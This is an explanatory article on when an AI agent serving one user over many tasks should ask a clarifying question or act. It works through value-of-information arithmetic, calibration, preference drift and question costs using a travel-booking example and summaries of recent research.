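# When an AI agent should ask its user and when it should act, over a sequence of tasks

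## What does it mean to choose between asking and acting over many tasks?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking travel or sending messages. People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know. Someone who types "get me a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday" hasn't specified a seat, a departure time or a maximum price, and the agent can either ask her or act on its best guess. Researchers have studied this choice for decades, under names such as preference elicitation (finding out what a person wants by questioning her) and mixed-initiative interaction (software and user sharing the lead). Most of that work concerns a single request. The problem changes when the same agent serves the same person for months, because the agent can reuse an answer from March to make a booking in June, which may lead to the wrong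 booking if the answer no longer applies.

### The parts of the problem

Suppose an assistant books travel and meals for a consultant called Ruth. Over six months she sends it 60 requests for flights, hotels, and dinners with clients. Each request is a task, and T is the number of tasks in the sequence, so T = 60. Ruth has preferences that affect many of these tasks (aisle or window, high floor or low, how early is too early), but the assistant cannot see her preferences. It has only her request, the options on sale, and its own records.

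*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in much this way. At every round the user has a hidden preference state, and the agent keeps a memory as its estimate of that state. The agent picks an action based on the instruction, the current scene and whatever it retrieves from memory. An action counts as an error if it isn't the one the user's true preferences call for, and the agent aims to keep its total errors over T rounds low. The memory is deliberately simple. It consists of short notes in ordinary language, kept separately for each user, which the program searches before it acts. When new feedback closely matches an old note, a language model rewrites the note; otherwise the program adds a new one. This memory connects the 60 errands into one sequence, so Ruth doesn't have to keep telling the assistant about aisle seats.

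At each task the assistant can ask, act, or postpone the question. Postponing might mean starting the flight search and asking about the seat only if the search turns up a real choice. That can save a question, but it can also do a lot of harm, depending on what information is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of delay within single tasks by removing a piece of the instructions and giving it to the agent at fixed points in its work. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the work succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, close to the 80% they managed with full instructions. Agents that learned it after 70% of the work did no better than agents that never learned it (39% against 40%). Information about which data to use kept its value until roughly halfway through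 the work. The samples are small, from 5 to 28 cases for each kind of information, but the pattern makes sense for Ruth too, since her assistant needs to know the city early but can wait until the payment page to ask about the seat.

The assistant's asking policy is the rule it uses to choose among these options. Its query rate is the share of tasks on which it asks. This rate is interesting mainly for how it changes over the 60 tasks.

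### Confidence, loss and regret

The agent's belief about Ruth is a set of probabilities, one for each thing she might want. Let p be its confidence in its best guess. If p = 0.6 for an aisle seat, the agent expects that guess to be right on about six in ten flights when it knows only this much about the traveller.

The assistant can use Bayes' rule to update p, the probability that Ruth wants the aisle, after she answers. Suppose p is 0.6 before the question and Ruth taps the wrong button one time in ten. The chance that she wants the aisle and taps "aisle" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance that she wants the window but taps "aisle" by mistake is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If she taps "aisle", p therefore rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93. If she taps "window", the assistant switches to the window with a confidence of about 0.86.

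Whether the question was worth Ruth's trouble depends on expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let c be the minutes of Ruth's time a question takes and s the minutes she loses if the assistant acts wrongly. Suppose c = 1 and s = 10, since rebooking in the middle of the night is a nuisance. At p = 0.6, acting straight away loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average. Asking takes 1 minute and, because one answer in ten is a slip, leaves an expected loss of another minute, for a total of 2, so the assistant should ask. The answer reduces the expected loss from bad seats by 3 minutes, and that reduction, before subtracting c, is the value of information. At p = 0.95, acting loses only half a minute on average, which is less than the question alone takes, so the assistant should act.

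Regret adds up such losses over the whole sequence and compares them with what a better-informed policy would have achieved. Suppose the assistant books ten flights, asks three times and still gets two seats wrong. At one minute per question and ten per wrong seat, its regret against an assistant that always knew Ruth's preferences is 3 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 23 minutes. Liang and colleagues also measure regret against an oracle that always knows the current preferences, but they count only mistakes, so the same ten flights would score 2. By that measure, an agent could ask its user before every task and look close to perfect. They track how often the agent needs feedback separately, but a policy that has to trade questions against errors needs both measured in the same unit.

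All of this arithmetic depends on p being calibrated, meaning that among the bookings where the assistant is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Suppose it makes 50 bookings at a stated confidence of 0.95 and Ruth is happy with 40 of them, a true rate of 0.8. The assistant calculated an expected loss of half a minute per booking, so it didn't ask. The actual expected loss was 2 minutes, twice the loss from asking, so it should have asked, even though it applied the rule correctly.

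### Where the problem comes from

The idea of putting a value on information goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory, which measures a fact's worth by how much it improves the expected result of the decision it informs. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to office software. His LookOut system read the e-mail a person had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked her if it passed one threshold, and opened the calendar if it passed a higher one. LookOut kept learning from its user, but it considered only the current message when choosing what to do. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated a series of questions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step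 by step when the true state can't be observed directly. His system holds a probability distribution over what the user might value, updates it after each answer, and eventually stops asking and decides. Each question carries a penalty. He showed that the system must look more than one question ahead, because two or three answers together may change a decision that no single answer could, and a short-sighted system would then ask nothing. But the user's preferences in his model never change, and the process ends with the decision. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied repeated tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person values from how she behaves, but one task is never enough to identify her values because infinitely many sets of values fit the same behaviour. In their version, an agent serves the same human over many tasks, and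 she demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent's plan surprises her by being clearly worse than her own. The paper gives an upper bound on the number of these surprises.

Boutilier's system learns before it acts, while the agent of Amin and colleagues learns mostly from its mistakes. Liang and colleagues combine these approaches, with questions before the agent acts and corrections afterwards. Researchers also still study the single-task version. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start from Horvitz and Boutilier, define the value of a question in essentially Howard's way, and train a language model to ask better questions about images people want made. In a study with 76 participants, the trained assistant got closer to the intended picture with fewer questions, but it carries nothing over from one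 picture to the next.

### What changes when the tasks repeat

Most obviously, answers can be reused. Suppose a hotel room on the wrong floor is only as bad for Ruth as losing 2 minutes, and the assistant's confidence is again 0.6. Acting without asking loses 0.8 minutes on average, which is less than the 1 minute the question takes, so asking isn't worthwhile for a single night. Over six nights, acting without asking loses 4.8 minutes, and one clear answer could prevent nearly all of that loss. An assistant that counts an answer's benefit only for the current task (current-task valuation) will never ask about the floor, while one that counts the benefit for every task where the answer will be used (cross-task valuation) will ask on the first night.

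Some answers can't be reused. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone-operating agents, includes the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The user's history shows which restaurant she means, so asking about it wastes her time, but no history shows how many people are coming tomorrow or at what time. Of the test's 130 tasks, 58.5% contain at least one detail like this that only the user can supply. That share reflects how the test was built and doesn't estimate how common such details are in ordinary life, but the distinction still applies there. An assistant that knew Ruth's lasting preferences perfectly would still have to ask about her dinners. Its query rate should fall as it learns, but there is no reason to expect it to reach zero.

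When an assistant acts and hears nothing, what it can learn depends on how reliably the user objects to mistakes. In the set-up of Amin and colleagues the human steps in whenever the agent's plan is bad enough, and in that of Liang and colleagues the user corrects wrong actions, so silence is evidence that the assistant acted acceptably. Real users report problems less reliably. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 10,337 cases where people repeated their request, 4,773 where they rephrased it, 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. For a coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns. These are chat logs, and a traveller stuck in a middle seat may be quicker to complain, but she may also change the seat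 herself without telling the assistant.

How much the assistant learns from silence depends on how often Ruth objects to a wrong seat. If she always objects, one silent flight raises p from 0.6 to 1. If she objects to only one wrong seat in ten, she is silent after every good booking and nine in ten bad ones, so one silent flight raises p only to 0.625. Ten silent flights in a row would raise it to about 0.81, but her single answer from the taxi was stronger evidence than all ten. An assistant that treats each silence as approval will be overconfident about her preferences by the second week.

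Preferences also change, which is called preference drift. Let h be the chance, per task, that a given preference changes. With h = 0.02, Ruth will change her mind about seats roughly once in 60 tasks, and the chance that a preference is still unchanged 20 tasks after she stated it is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%. Ning and colleagues include a user whose older flights are mostly by the window and whose recent ones are all on the aisle, so an agent that follows the most frequent choice books the wrong seat. Some apparent changes are exceptions, and Liang and colleagues illustrate both with a user called Kate. She says she likes Coke, but later turns it down because she prefers tea when she is tired. Later still, she prefers coffee when tired. The agent should add the tea as an exception to its note about Coke, then replace the tea with coffee. An agent that confuses exceptions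 with changes will either discard a preference that still holds or keep one that is out of date. Feedback in practice may be less clear than Kate's. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) urges designers to plan for users who ignore the assistant, comment on only part of what it did, or contradict themselves.

### Stopping too early and never stopping

Because answers accumulate, every asking policy contains a stopping rule, the condition under which the agent stops asking about a preference and relies on its own belief. A bad rule makes the agent stop too early or too late. Premature autonomy means acting without asking while the expected loss from error is still larger than the burden of a question, c. If c = 1 and s = 10, booking Ruth's seat without asking at a true confidence of 0.8 is premature, because the expected loss is 2. Over-asking means continuing to ask questions whose answers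 are worth less than c, such as checking the aisle seat on the fortieth flight when she has confirmed it on each of the last ten.

Liang and colleagues show how a rule that seems sensible, asking only when in doubt, produces premature autonomy. They tested an agent on simulated household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink. It could ask before acting but took no corrections afterwards. The agent wrote down users' answers and stopped asking once it had no doubt about their preferences. When those preferences changed, it still had no doubt, so it kept acting on its old notes. It ended with a success rate of 35.7%, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory.

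An agent can also ask too little and too much at the same time. Ning and colleagues tested seven agents with a simulated user. The agents asked for at most about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, yet between 23% and 40% of what they did ask for was unnecessary, because the history already showed it, it made no difference, or they had already asked for it. Simply making the agents ask more or ask less would therefore not have fixed both problems.

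Users notice needless questions more easily than mistakes the assistant makes by not asking. Ruth notices every needless question immediately and can tell the assistant to stop. But if it books dinner at a restaurant she no longer likes, she may not say anything, and the assistant will record the booking as a success.

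## When is a question worth asking for the task at hand?

Ruth's complaints are a poor guide to when to ask, so her assistant has to work out how useful an answer would be before it asks. Suppose for now that it knows how much of a burden a question is to her and considers only the current booking.

### The rule for a single task

An answer helps Ruth only if it could lead the assistant to do something different. Before it asks, the assistant must pick the one option that does best on average over everything she might want. Once it has an answer it can pick again, and its choice can depend on what she replied. The value of information compares these two choices. Write b for the assistant's current belief, V(b) for the expected utility of the best option under that belief, and b_y for its belief after the answer y. For a question q,

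VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The assistant should ask if VoI(q) is greater than c.

With two options and an answer that is certain to be right, this becomes very short. Acting on the best guess has an expected loss of s(1 − p), and a perfect answer removes all of it. The answer is therefore worth s(1 − p), and the assistant should ask when

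s(1 − p) > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/s

With c = 1 minute and s = 10 minutes, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.9. Even when answers are unreliable, s(1 − p) is an upper limit on the benefit of asking, because no answer or series of answers can be worth more than complete certainty. If s(1 − p) is smaller than c, the assistant can act at once without considering which question it might ask. Rao and Daumé used the value of perfect information to rank clarifying questions in 2018, as Gulati and colleagues note in their history of the idea.

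The value of an answer, before subtracting c, is never negative. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Intuitively, the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and still has the same options after asking. The second assumption fails if the last aisle seat sells while the assistant waits for Ruth to get out of a meeting and answer.

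A fact can matter a great deal to the user and still not be worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a solver computes how much the agent can lose by not knowing each missing fact. In one task, the agent blends sweets for profit. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also change what the agent is allowed to do. If Ruth's assistant needs her consent to exceed her budget, asking can be worthwhile even if the assistant is sure she will say yes.

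### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose p = 0.7 for the aisle and Ruth again taps the wrong button one time in ten. She taps "aisle" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which raises the assistant's confidence in the aisle to about 0.95. She taps "window" with probability 0.34, and the assistant's confidence in the window is then about 0.79. The assistant should follow her answer in both cases, and her answer is right 90% of the time. Asking therefore raises the chance of a correct booking from 0.7 to 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.2 × s, or 2 minutes if s = 10.

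Now suppose p = 0.92. If Ruth taps "window", she either wants the aisle and slipped (0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092) or wants the window and tapped correctly (0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072). The aisle is still more likely, at 56%, so the assistant would book it whatever she tapped. It would be right 92% of the time with or without the question, so the answer has zero value, however high the stakes s.

With two options, an answer of reliability r is worth s(r − p) if r is greater than p, and nothing otherwise. So the assistant should stop asking at a lower confidence when answers are less reliable. With c = 1 and s = 10, it should ask below a confidence of 0.9 if Ruth never makes a mistake, but only below 0.8 if she is wrong one time in ten.

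This assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a wrongly booked aisle seat wastes 20 minutes of Ruth's time and a wrongly booked window seat wastes 10. At p = 0.92, if Ruth answers "window", the assistant should now switch the booking to a window seat. She is still slightly more likely to want the aisle, but a wrong window booking would waste less of her time. Her answer is now worth about half a minute, which is still less than c.

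### Stakes and reversibility

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper that first appeared in 1991 and dealt with medical tests, give a formula for where this tipping point lies. Let B be the benefit of acting when the agent's hypothesis is true and C the cost of acting when it is false. The agent should act if its confidence is above

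p* = C / (C + B)

and a test is worthless if every possible result leaves the confidence on the same side of p*.

Suppose Ruth's calendar shows that a Friday meeting has moved, and the assistant is 80% sure she will want a later flight home. If she does, changing the flight for her saves her 5 minutes. On a flexible ticket, a mistaken change takes her 3 minutes to reverse, so p* = 3/8. The assistant should change the flight without asking, since even a perfect answer would save only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes on average. On a fixed ticket, a mistaken change wastes 45 minutes of her time, so p* = 45/50 = 0.9. The assistant is still only 80% sure, so without an answer it should leave the flight alone. A perfect answer would save 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes on average, so it should ask.

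For this reason, an agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed number can't do well across different tasks. With c = 1, the break-even confidence 1 − c/s is 0.9 for a seat (s = 10), 0.998 for a non-refundable ticket to what may be the wrong city (s = 500), and 0.33 for a choice of newspaper (s = 1.5). The better of two guesses is always at least 50% likely, so the assistant should never ask about the newspaper. An agent with its threshold fixed at 0.9 would ask Ruth needless questions about newspapers and could still send her to the wrong city one time in ten.

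*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in two guessing games. Each question deducted 0.05 points, and a correct answer earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. An agent that asked until it was 90% confident used 17 questions on an alpaca it had already identified by the eighth. In the diagnosis game, it reached 90% after nine questions, stopped, and was wrong. The agent that calculated the value of each question stopped after eight in the animal game, when it was only 55% confident, but asked 13 in the diagnosis game and reached a different conclusion. The researchers chose these games to illustrate the mechanism, so the results don't show how often it matters.

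When an act can be reversed, a mistake does less harm, and the user's reaction to it also gives the agent information. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, analyse a shopper who must choose between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. She pays for the time she spends learning about the new product before she chooses. If she can return it for a fee, she can also learn by using it, which gives her better evidence than reviews. The option to return it makes her investigate less before choosing. A low fee makes her choose earlier, while a high fee makes her more inclined to stay with the familiar product. An assistant that can cheaply undo its bookings should likewise ask less and be more willing to try a booking.

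But this works only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose Ruth can change a wrong seat in 2 minutes if she spots it in time, and loses the usual 10 if she doesn't. At p = 0.6, if she spots every mistake, booking without asking loses her an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than a question would take. If she spots one mistake in ten, she loses an average of 0.4 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10), or about 3.7 minutes. Skipping the question makes sense only if she catches at least about 94% of wrong seats. A free cancellation policy is therefore a weak reason not to ask a user who rarely checks her bookings.

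### Questions that pay only together

So far the assistant has judged one question at a time, which is the short-sightedness Boutilier warned about. Suppose p = 0.92 and Ruth's answers are right 90% of the time. A single answer can't change the booking, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead won't ask. But if it can ask two different questions about the seat, and her errors are independent, two answers in favour of the window raise the confidence in the window from 0.08 to about 0.88 and change the booking. The assistant then books the right seat 97.6% of the time instead of 92%, a gain of about 0.056s. It needs the second question only if the first answer favours the window, so it asks 1.16 questions on average. If a wrong seat loses Ruth 100 minutes and each question takes one minute, the plan saves about 5.6 minutes on average in exchange for 1.16 minutes of questions.

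The effect can occur even when every answer is perfectly reliable. Suppose the assistant must order one taxi or two after a dinner, and one is enough if Ruth's hotel and her client's are on the same side of the river. Each hotel is equally likely to be on either side. Learning the location of only one hotel leaves the chance that they can share at 50%, but learning both tells the assistant exactly what to order. Whether they need two taxis is an "exclusive or" of the two locations, the logical function that *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses to show the same effect.

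Tang and colleagues found a case of this in a task about planning shared rides, where one missing fact was that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. This rule made no difference to the plan for an agent that knew only the written records, but an agent that knew all the other missing facts could lose 14.1% of the best plan's value by not knowing the rule. (Their measure considers the worst case instead of weighting cases by probability, but it is also zero when one plan is best either way.) The reverse happened with the time at which one vehicle had to return, which was worth 35.3% by itself but only 0.7% once the agent knew everything else. So the value of a question depends on what else the agent has asked or will ask.

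*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the value of information for a decision lacks diminishing returns, even in very simple models. If each extra observation added less than the one before, a program that always takes the best next observation would be guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. The paper also shows that computing the exact value of a set of observations quickly becomes intractable.

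Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise. Their program first checks whether any single test is worth its cost. If none is, it ranks the tests by net value and calculates what the top two would be worth together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its total cost, the program runs the top test and starts the calculation again. This would find the pair of taxi questions, though it can miss a useful pair in which one test ranks low. It is less clear how much a short-sighted agent loses in practice. They cite a 1968 study in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. The harm should be greatest when the agent is already fairly confident and a mistake would be very serious, because one more answer would then rarely change its decision.

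### Letting a language model supply the numbers

The probabilities were given in the examples above, but a real assistant has to estimate them. The two most direct attempts to apply the formula both get these estimates from a language model.

Dong and colleagues presented their method at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The agent starts with a list of possible user intents, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases, and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each. The model then generates a few questions, each with a small set of possible answers, and predicts how the user would reply to each question under each intent. The agent adds each possible reply to the conversation as if the user had given it, gets new probabilities from the model, and calculates the expected reward of the best action. It averages these rewards over the replies to a question,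 then subtracts the expected reward of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks the user that question. The researchers, not the model, set the rewards and the penalty per question.

They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games (which they scored together), a choice among three flights, and an online shopping task with details removed from the request. The rival agents never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they felt unsure, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. In the guessing games with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent that calculated values scored 14.14 points, the best threshold agent 11.49, and the agent that asked when unsure 10.26. But an agent that used up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. In the flight task, the agent that calculated values led by 0.35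 to 0.32 at the lower penalty. In the shopping task with a penalty of 0.05, the agent that never asked scored 0.54, slightly above the 0.52 of the agent that calculated values.

The calculating agent stopped after about 12 questions and identified 76% of the animals, while the agent with 20 fixed questions identified 87% and scored higher. The eight extra questions subtracted about 0.08 points per game but gained 0.11, so they were worth asking. An agent that looks only one question ahead would stop too early in this way, although poor probability estimates could have the same effect.

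Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty for each question in the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each penalty, they compared their agent with the best competing agent they found by trying nine settings.

| Cost per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Score with calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
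| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best rival changes from row to row, which supports the paper's claim that thresholds need retuning whenever the cost changes. The paper's own agent needed no retuning and clearly beat the others at a cost of 0.05. In the last row, however, it did worse than an agent that never asks. An agent with correct estimates can't do worse than that on average, because every question it asks is worth more than it costs. The result suggests that the agent overestimated how much the answers would help.

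In REVOIR, a program by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model writes five guesses in ordinary language about what the user means, instead of using a fixed list of intents. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The model then proposes five questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the user's reply, drafts the response it would then give, and rates how well that response would serve the user. The model therefore estimates the utilities as well as the beliefs. Messages carry no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty rises steadily beyond that.

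They also built a version that asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most, a common alternative to value of information. A question about morning or afternoon flights might tell the assistant a lot about Ruth, but it is useless if both flights on sale leave at nine. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty-reducing version asked up to nine questions and scored at most 0.54 out of 1 for correctness. REVOIR scored 0.55 with between five and six questions. The margins are narrow. Answering without asking anything scored 0.49, and a model given the correct answer to rephrase scored only 0.62. An agent that generated 20 attempts each time and followed the majority did better than REVOIR, at 0.56, but used more than three times as much text.

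The gap was wider in a simulated kitchen, where the agent prepared meals for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B and some example users in its instructions, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched that agent, but it asked about one eleventh as many questions.

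REVOIR can also factor in later corrections when deciding whether to ask. In one version of the factual task, the simulated user could reject a wrong answer and explain what she meant, and the program compared asking first with answering first and waiting for a correction. With a generous word allowance, its questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4 per conversation and the user made 1.2 corrections, so her total effort fell, while the answers became slightly more accurate. With the tightest allowance, her total effort rose a little, from 1.9 to 2.2 interventions. An agent that asked until its uncertainty was low went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, because its rule didn't account for corrections.

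### How far to trust the estimates

The formula depends on good calibration. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. For safety, calibration matters more for diseases, because the diagnosis carried ten times the reward. The check also covered only the top guess, while the formula uses the whole set of probabilities. A model's confidence in its top guess could match how often that guess is right while its other probabilities are badly off, leading it to choose poor questions.

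Estimated utilities are harder to check, because there is often no correct value to compare them with. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged conversations and compared their judgements with those of the simulated user and of the language model that graded the answers. People agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that it rejected. When people preferred one of two answers, the grader agreed in 41 of 57 cases. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a plain answer with no questions beat all the interactive methods, partly because the model listed every possible reading of the question and the grader didn't penalise length. That result may be fair in one respect, since a response that suits every reading removes the need to ask, but for Ruth the equivalent would be to book both seats.

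The assumption about corrections is more doubtful. REVOIR estimates the chance that the user will correct it as one minus its confidence in its best guess, which assumes that she corrects every mistake and accepts every good answer. The simulated user behaved roughly like that, but the chat logs that Hong and colleagues searched suggest that real users often don't. An agent that relied on this estimate with a silent user would ask too little. The REVOIR researchers also tested an inattentive simulated user, who brushed off a fifth of the requests for clarification with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods they compared when its first answer was final. They haven't yet tested it in live conversations with people.

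Despite these weaknesses, an explicit calculation may still be better than leaving the choice to the model's judgement. When Tang and colleagues let four recent models choose their own questions in the planning tasks, the models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. On the largest tasks this small difference disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered, despite asking about 11 questions per task.

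## What does a question cost the user?

The break-even confidence 1 − c/s depends on the burden of a question, c, as much as on the stakes, s. So far, c has been one minute of Ruth's time, but a question can burden her in other ways. It may interrupt a meeting, be the seventh that morning, or touch on something she would rather keep to herself. Designers can include these burdens in a formula in several ways, and their choice affects how an agent behaves.

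### Flat, rising and capped prices

The simplest model gives every question the same cost, c, so n questions cost c × n. Dong and colleagues used this linear cost in their guessing games. In this model, the twentieth question costs Ruth as much as the first, and the assistant stops asking only when the remaining answers are worth less than c.

In other models, each question in a conversation burdens the user more than the one before. Suppose Ruth asks for a two-day trip to Lisbon and leaves six details open. The table shows how many minutes a reliable answer about each detail would save her, assuming no answer changes the value of another. The last two columns show the burden of each question, first as a constant one minute and then as an amount that rises by a minute with every question.

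| Open detail | Value of the answer | Flat price | Rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel district | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Departure time | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Restaurant for a client dinner | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Transfer from the airport | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Breakfast | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Newspaper | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

If each question has the same cost, the assistant should ask five, which leaves Ruth 17.5 − 5 = 12.5 minutes better off. If the cost rises with each question, it should stop after three, for a gain of 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 minutes. If it assumes a flat cost when the cost is rising, it will still ask five, and she will gain only 17.5 − 15 = 2.5 minutes.

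If each question in a conversation burdens the user more than the last, the assistant also has a reason to spread its questions over several tasks. If the burden drops back to one minute with each new booking, six questions in one conversation add up to 21 minutes, while one question on each of six bookings adds up to 6 minutes. Spreading questions out works for lasting preferences that can wait, such as breakfast, but not for the hotel district, which the assistant needs to know for the current booking.

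Pranav M R and colleagues trained their image assistant with a simulated user who could stop answering, which comes close to treating each question as a greater burden than the last. For a request with ten missing details, their formula gives about a 3% chance that the user stops after the first answer. If she gets that far, the chance is 13% after the fifth answer and 49% after the ninth. A trivial question may use up the last answer she is willing to give, so the assistant should ask the most valuable questions first. The researchers thought that training with impatient users might teach the assistant to do this. When tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the missing details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by an assistant trained with patient users.

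A hard budget limits the number of questions without penalizing those within the limit. The real cost of a question is then the best later question it displaces. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets with eight language models in simulated customer service, where users gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one, two and three questions preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the benefit that unlimited asking had over asking nothing. Questions beyond a three-question limit gave about half as much benefit per unit of user effort as the average question. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced users' effort by only 16%, and a filter based on each question's estimated information gain didn't reduce it at all.

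If each question burdens Ruth more than the last, a limit of two questions leaves her 7 minutes better off, close to the best possible 7.5. But if every question burdens her equally, the same limit leaves her 8 minutes better off instead of 12.5. A limit also applies regardless of the stakes, so it could block the one question that would have prevented a non-refundable booking to the wrong city.

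### What to count

All these models measure the burden on the user by the number of questions, which can be misleading. In the human study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, but the trained assistant's questions were longer, and so were the replies. Training reduced the burden by 43% if it is measured in questions and by 18% if it is measured in minutes, but increased it by 37% if it is measured in words.

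Zhang and colleagues charge one unit for each question and add two surcharges:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here a language model scores each message from 0 to 20 for how easy it is to read (r) and from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be (v). "Aisle or window?" would cost 1 unit if it scored r = 20 and v = 10. A muddled message with r = 8 about something Ruth had already explained (v = 0) would cost 2.6 units.

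An extra penalty for useless questions makes sense if they also irritate people, even though the value of information already excludes such questions. There is some evidence that they do. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of their clear judgements they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring. Almost all of this agreement came from the usefulness score, while the number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' judgements little better than chance. However, the annotators were only reading simulated conversations, and someone who has to answer the questions may care more about their length.

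A question can also intrude on the user's privacy, which is separate from the time it takes and the irritation it causes. To book a dinner, the assistant could ask Ruth "Do you have any medical conditions?" or "Are there any dishes to avoid?" Both questions take about a minute and would lead to the same restaurant, but the first makes her disclose much more. If a model adds a separate burden d for disclosure, the total burden of a question is c + d, and the assistant picks the less intrusive wording. The burden c ends once Ruth answers, but she remains exposed for as long as the assistant keeps the note. Storing an answer therefore saves her from repeating it but increases d.

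### The price of a bad moment

How much an interruption bothers the user also depends on when it comes. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted 16 students who were editing documents, summarising videos and searching the web. Each interruption was a full-screen window in which the student had to choose a title for a news story. The researchers predicted that the best moments would fall between recognisable steps, such as just after a correction, and the worst in the middle of a step. Annoyance was 56% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best, and frustration was 49% higher. In the introduction, the researchers describe the annoyance figure as a 56% reduction from worst to best, which would be a larger effect. Timing made no detectable difference to how quickly the students got back to work, although the log recorded only whole seconds.

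In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) showed even more clearly that interruptions can add strain without adding working time. They had 48 people answer e-mails as a personnel manager, with a "supervisor" interrupting every two minutes in some rounds. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, people finished the interrupted rounds in 20 to 21 minutes and the uninterrupted ones in almost 23, with no more errors. But they wrote shorter messages when interrupted, and they rated their stress above 9 on a 20-point scale, up from 6.9. An assistant that measured its interruptions only by lost working time would miss this added stress.

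The topic of the supervisor's questions, whether personnel or hot dogs for the company party, made no difference to working time. But an earlier experiment, *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000), found that people took longer to deal with and recover from irrelevant messages than relevant ones. So it isn't clear how much an assistant gains by asking only about the subject Ruth is already thinking about.

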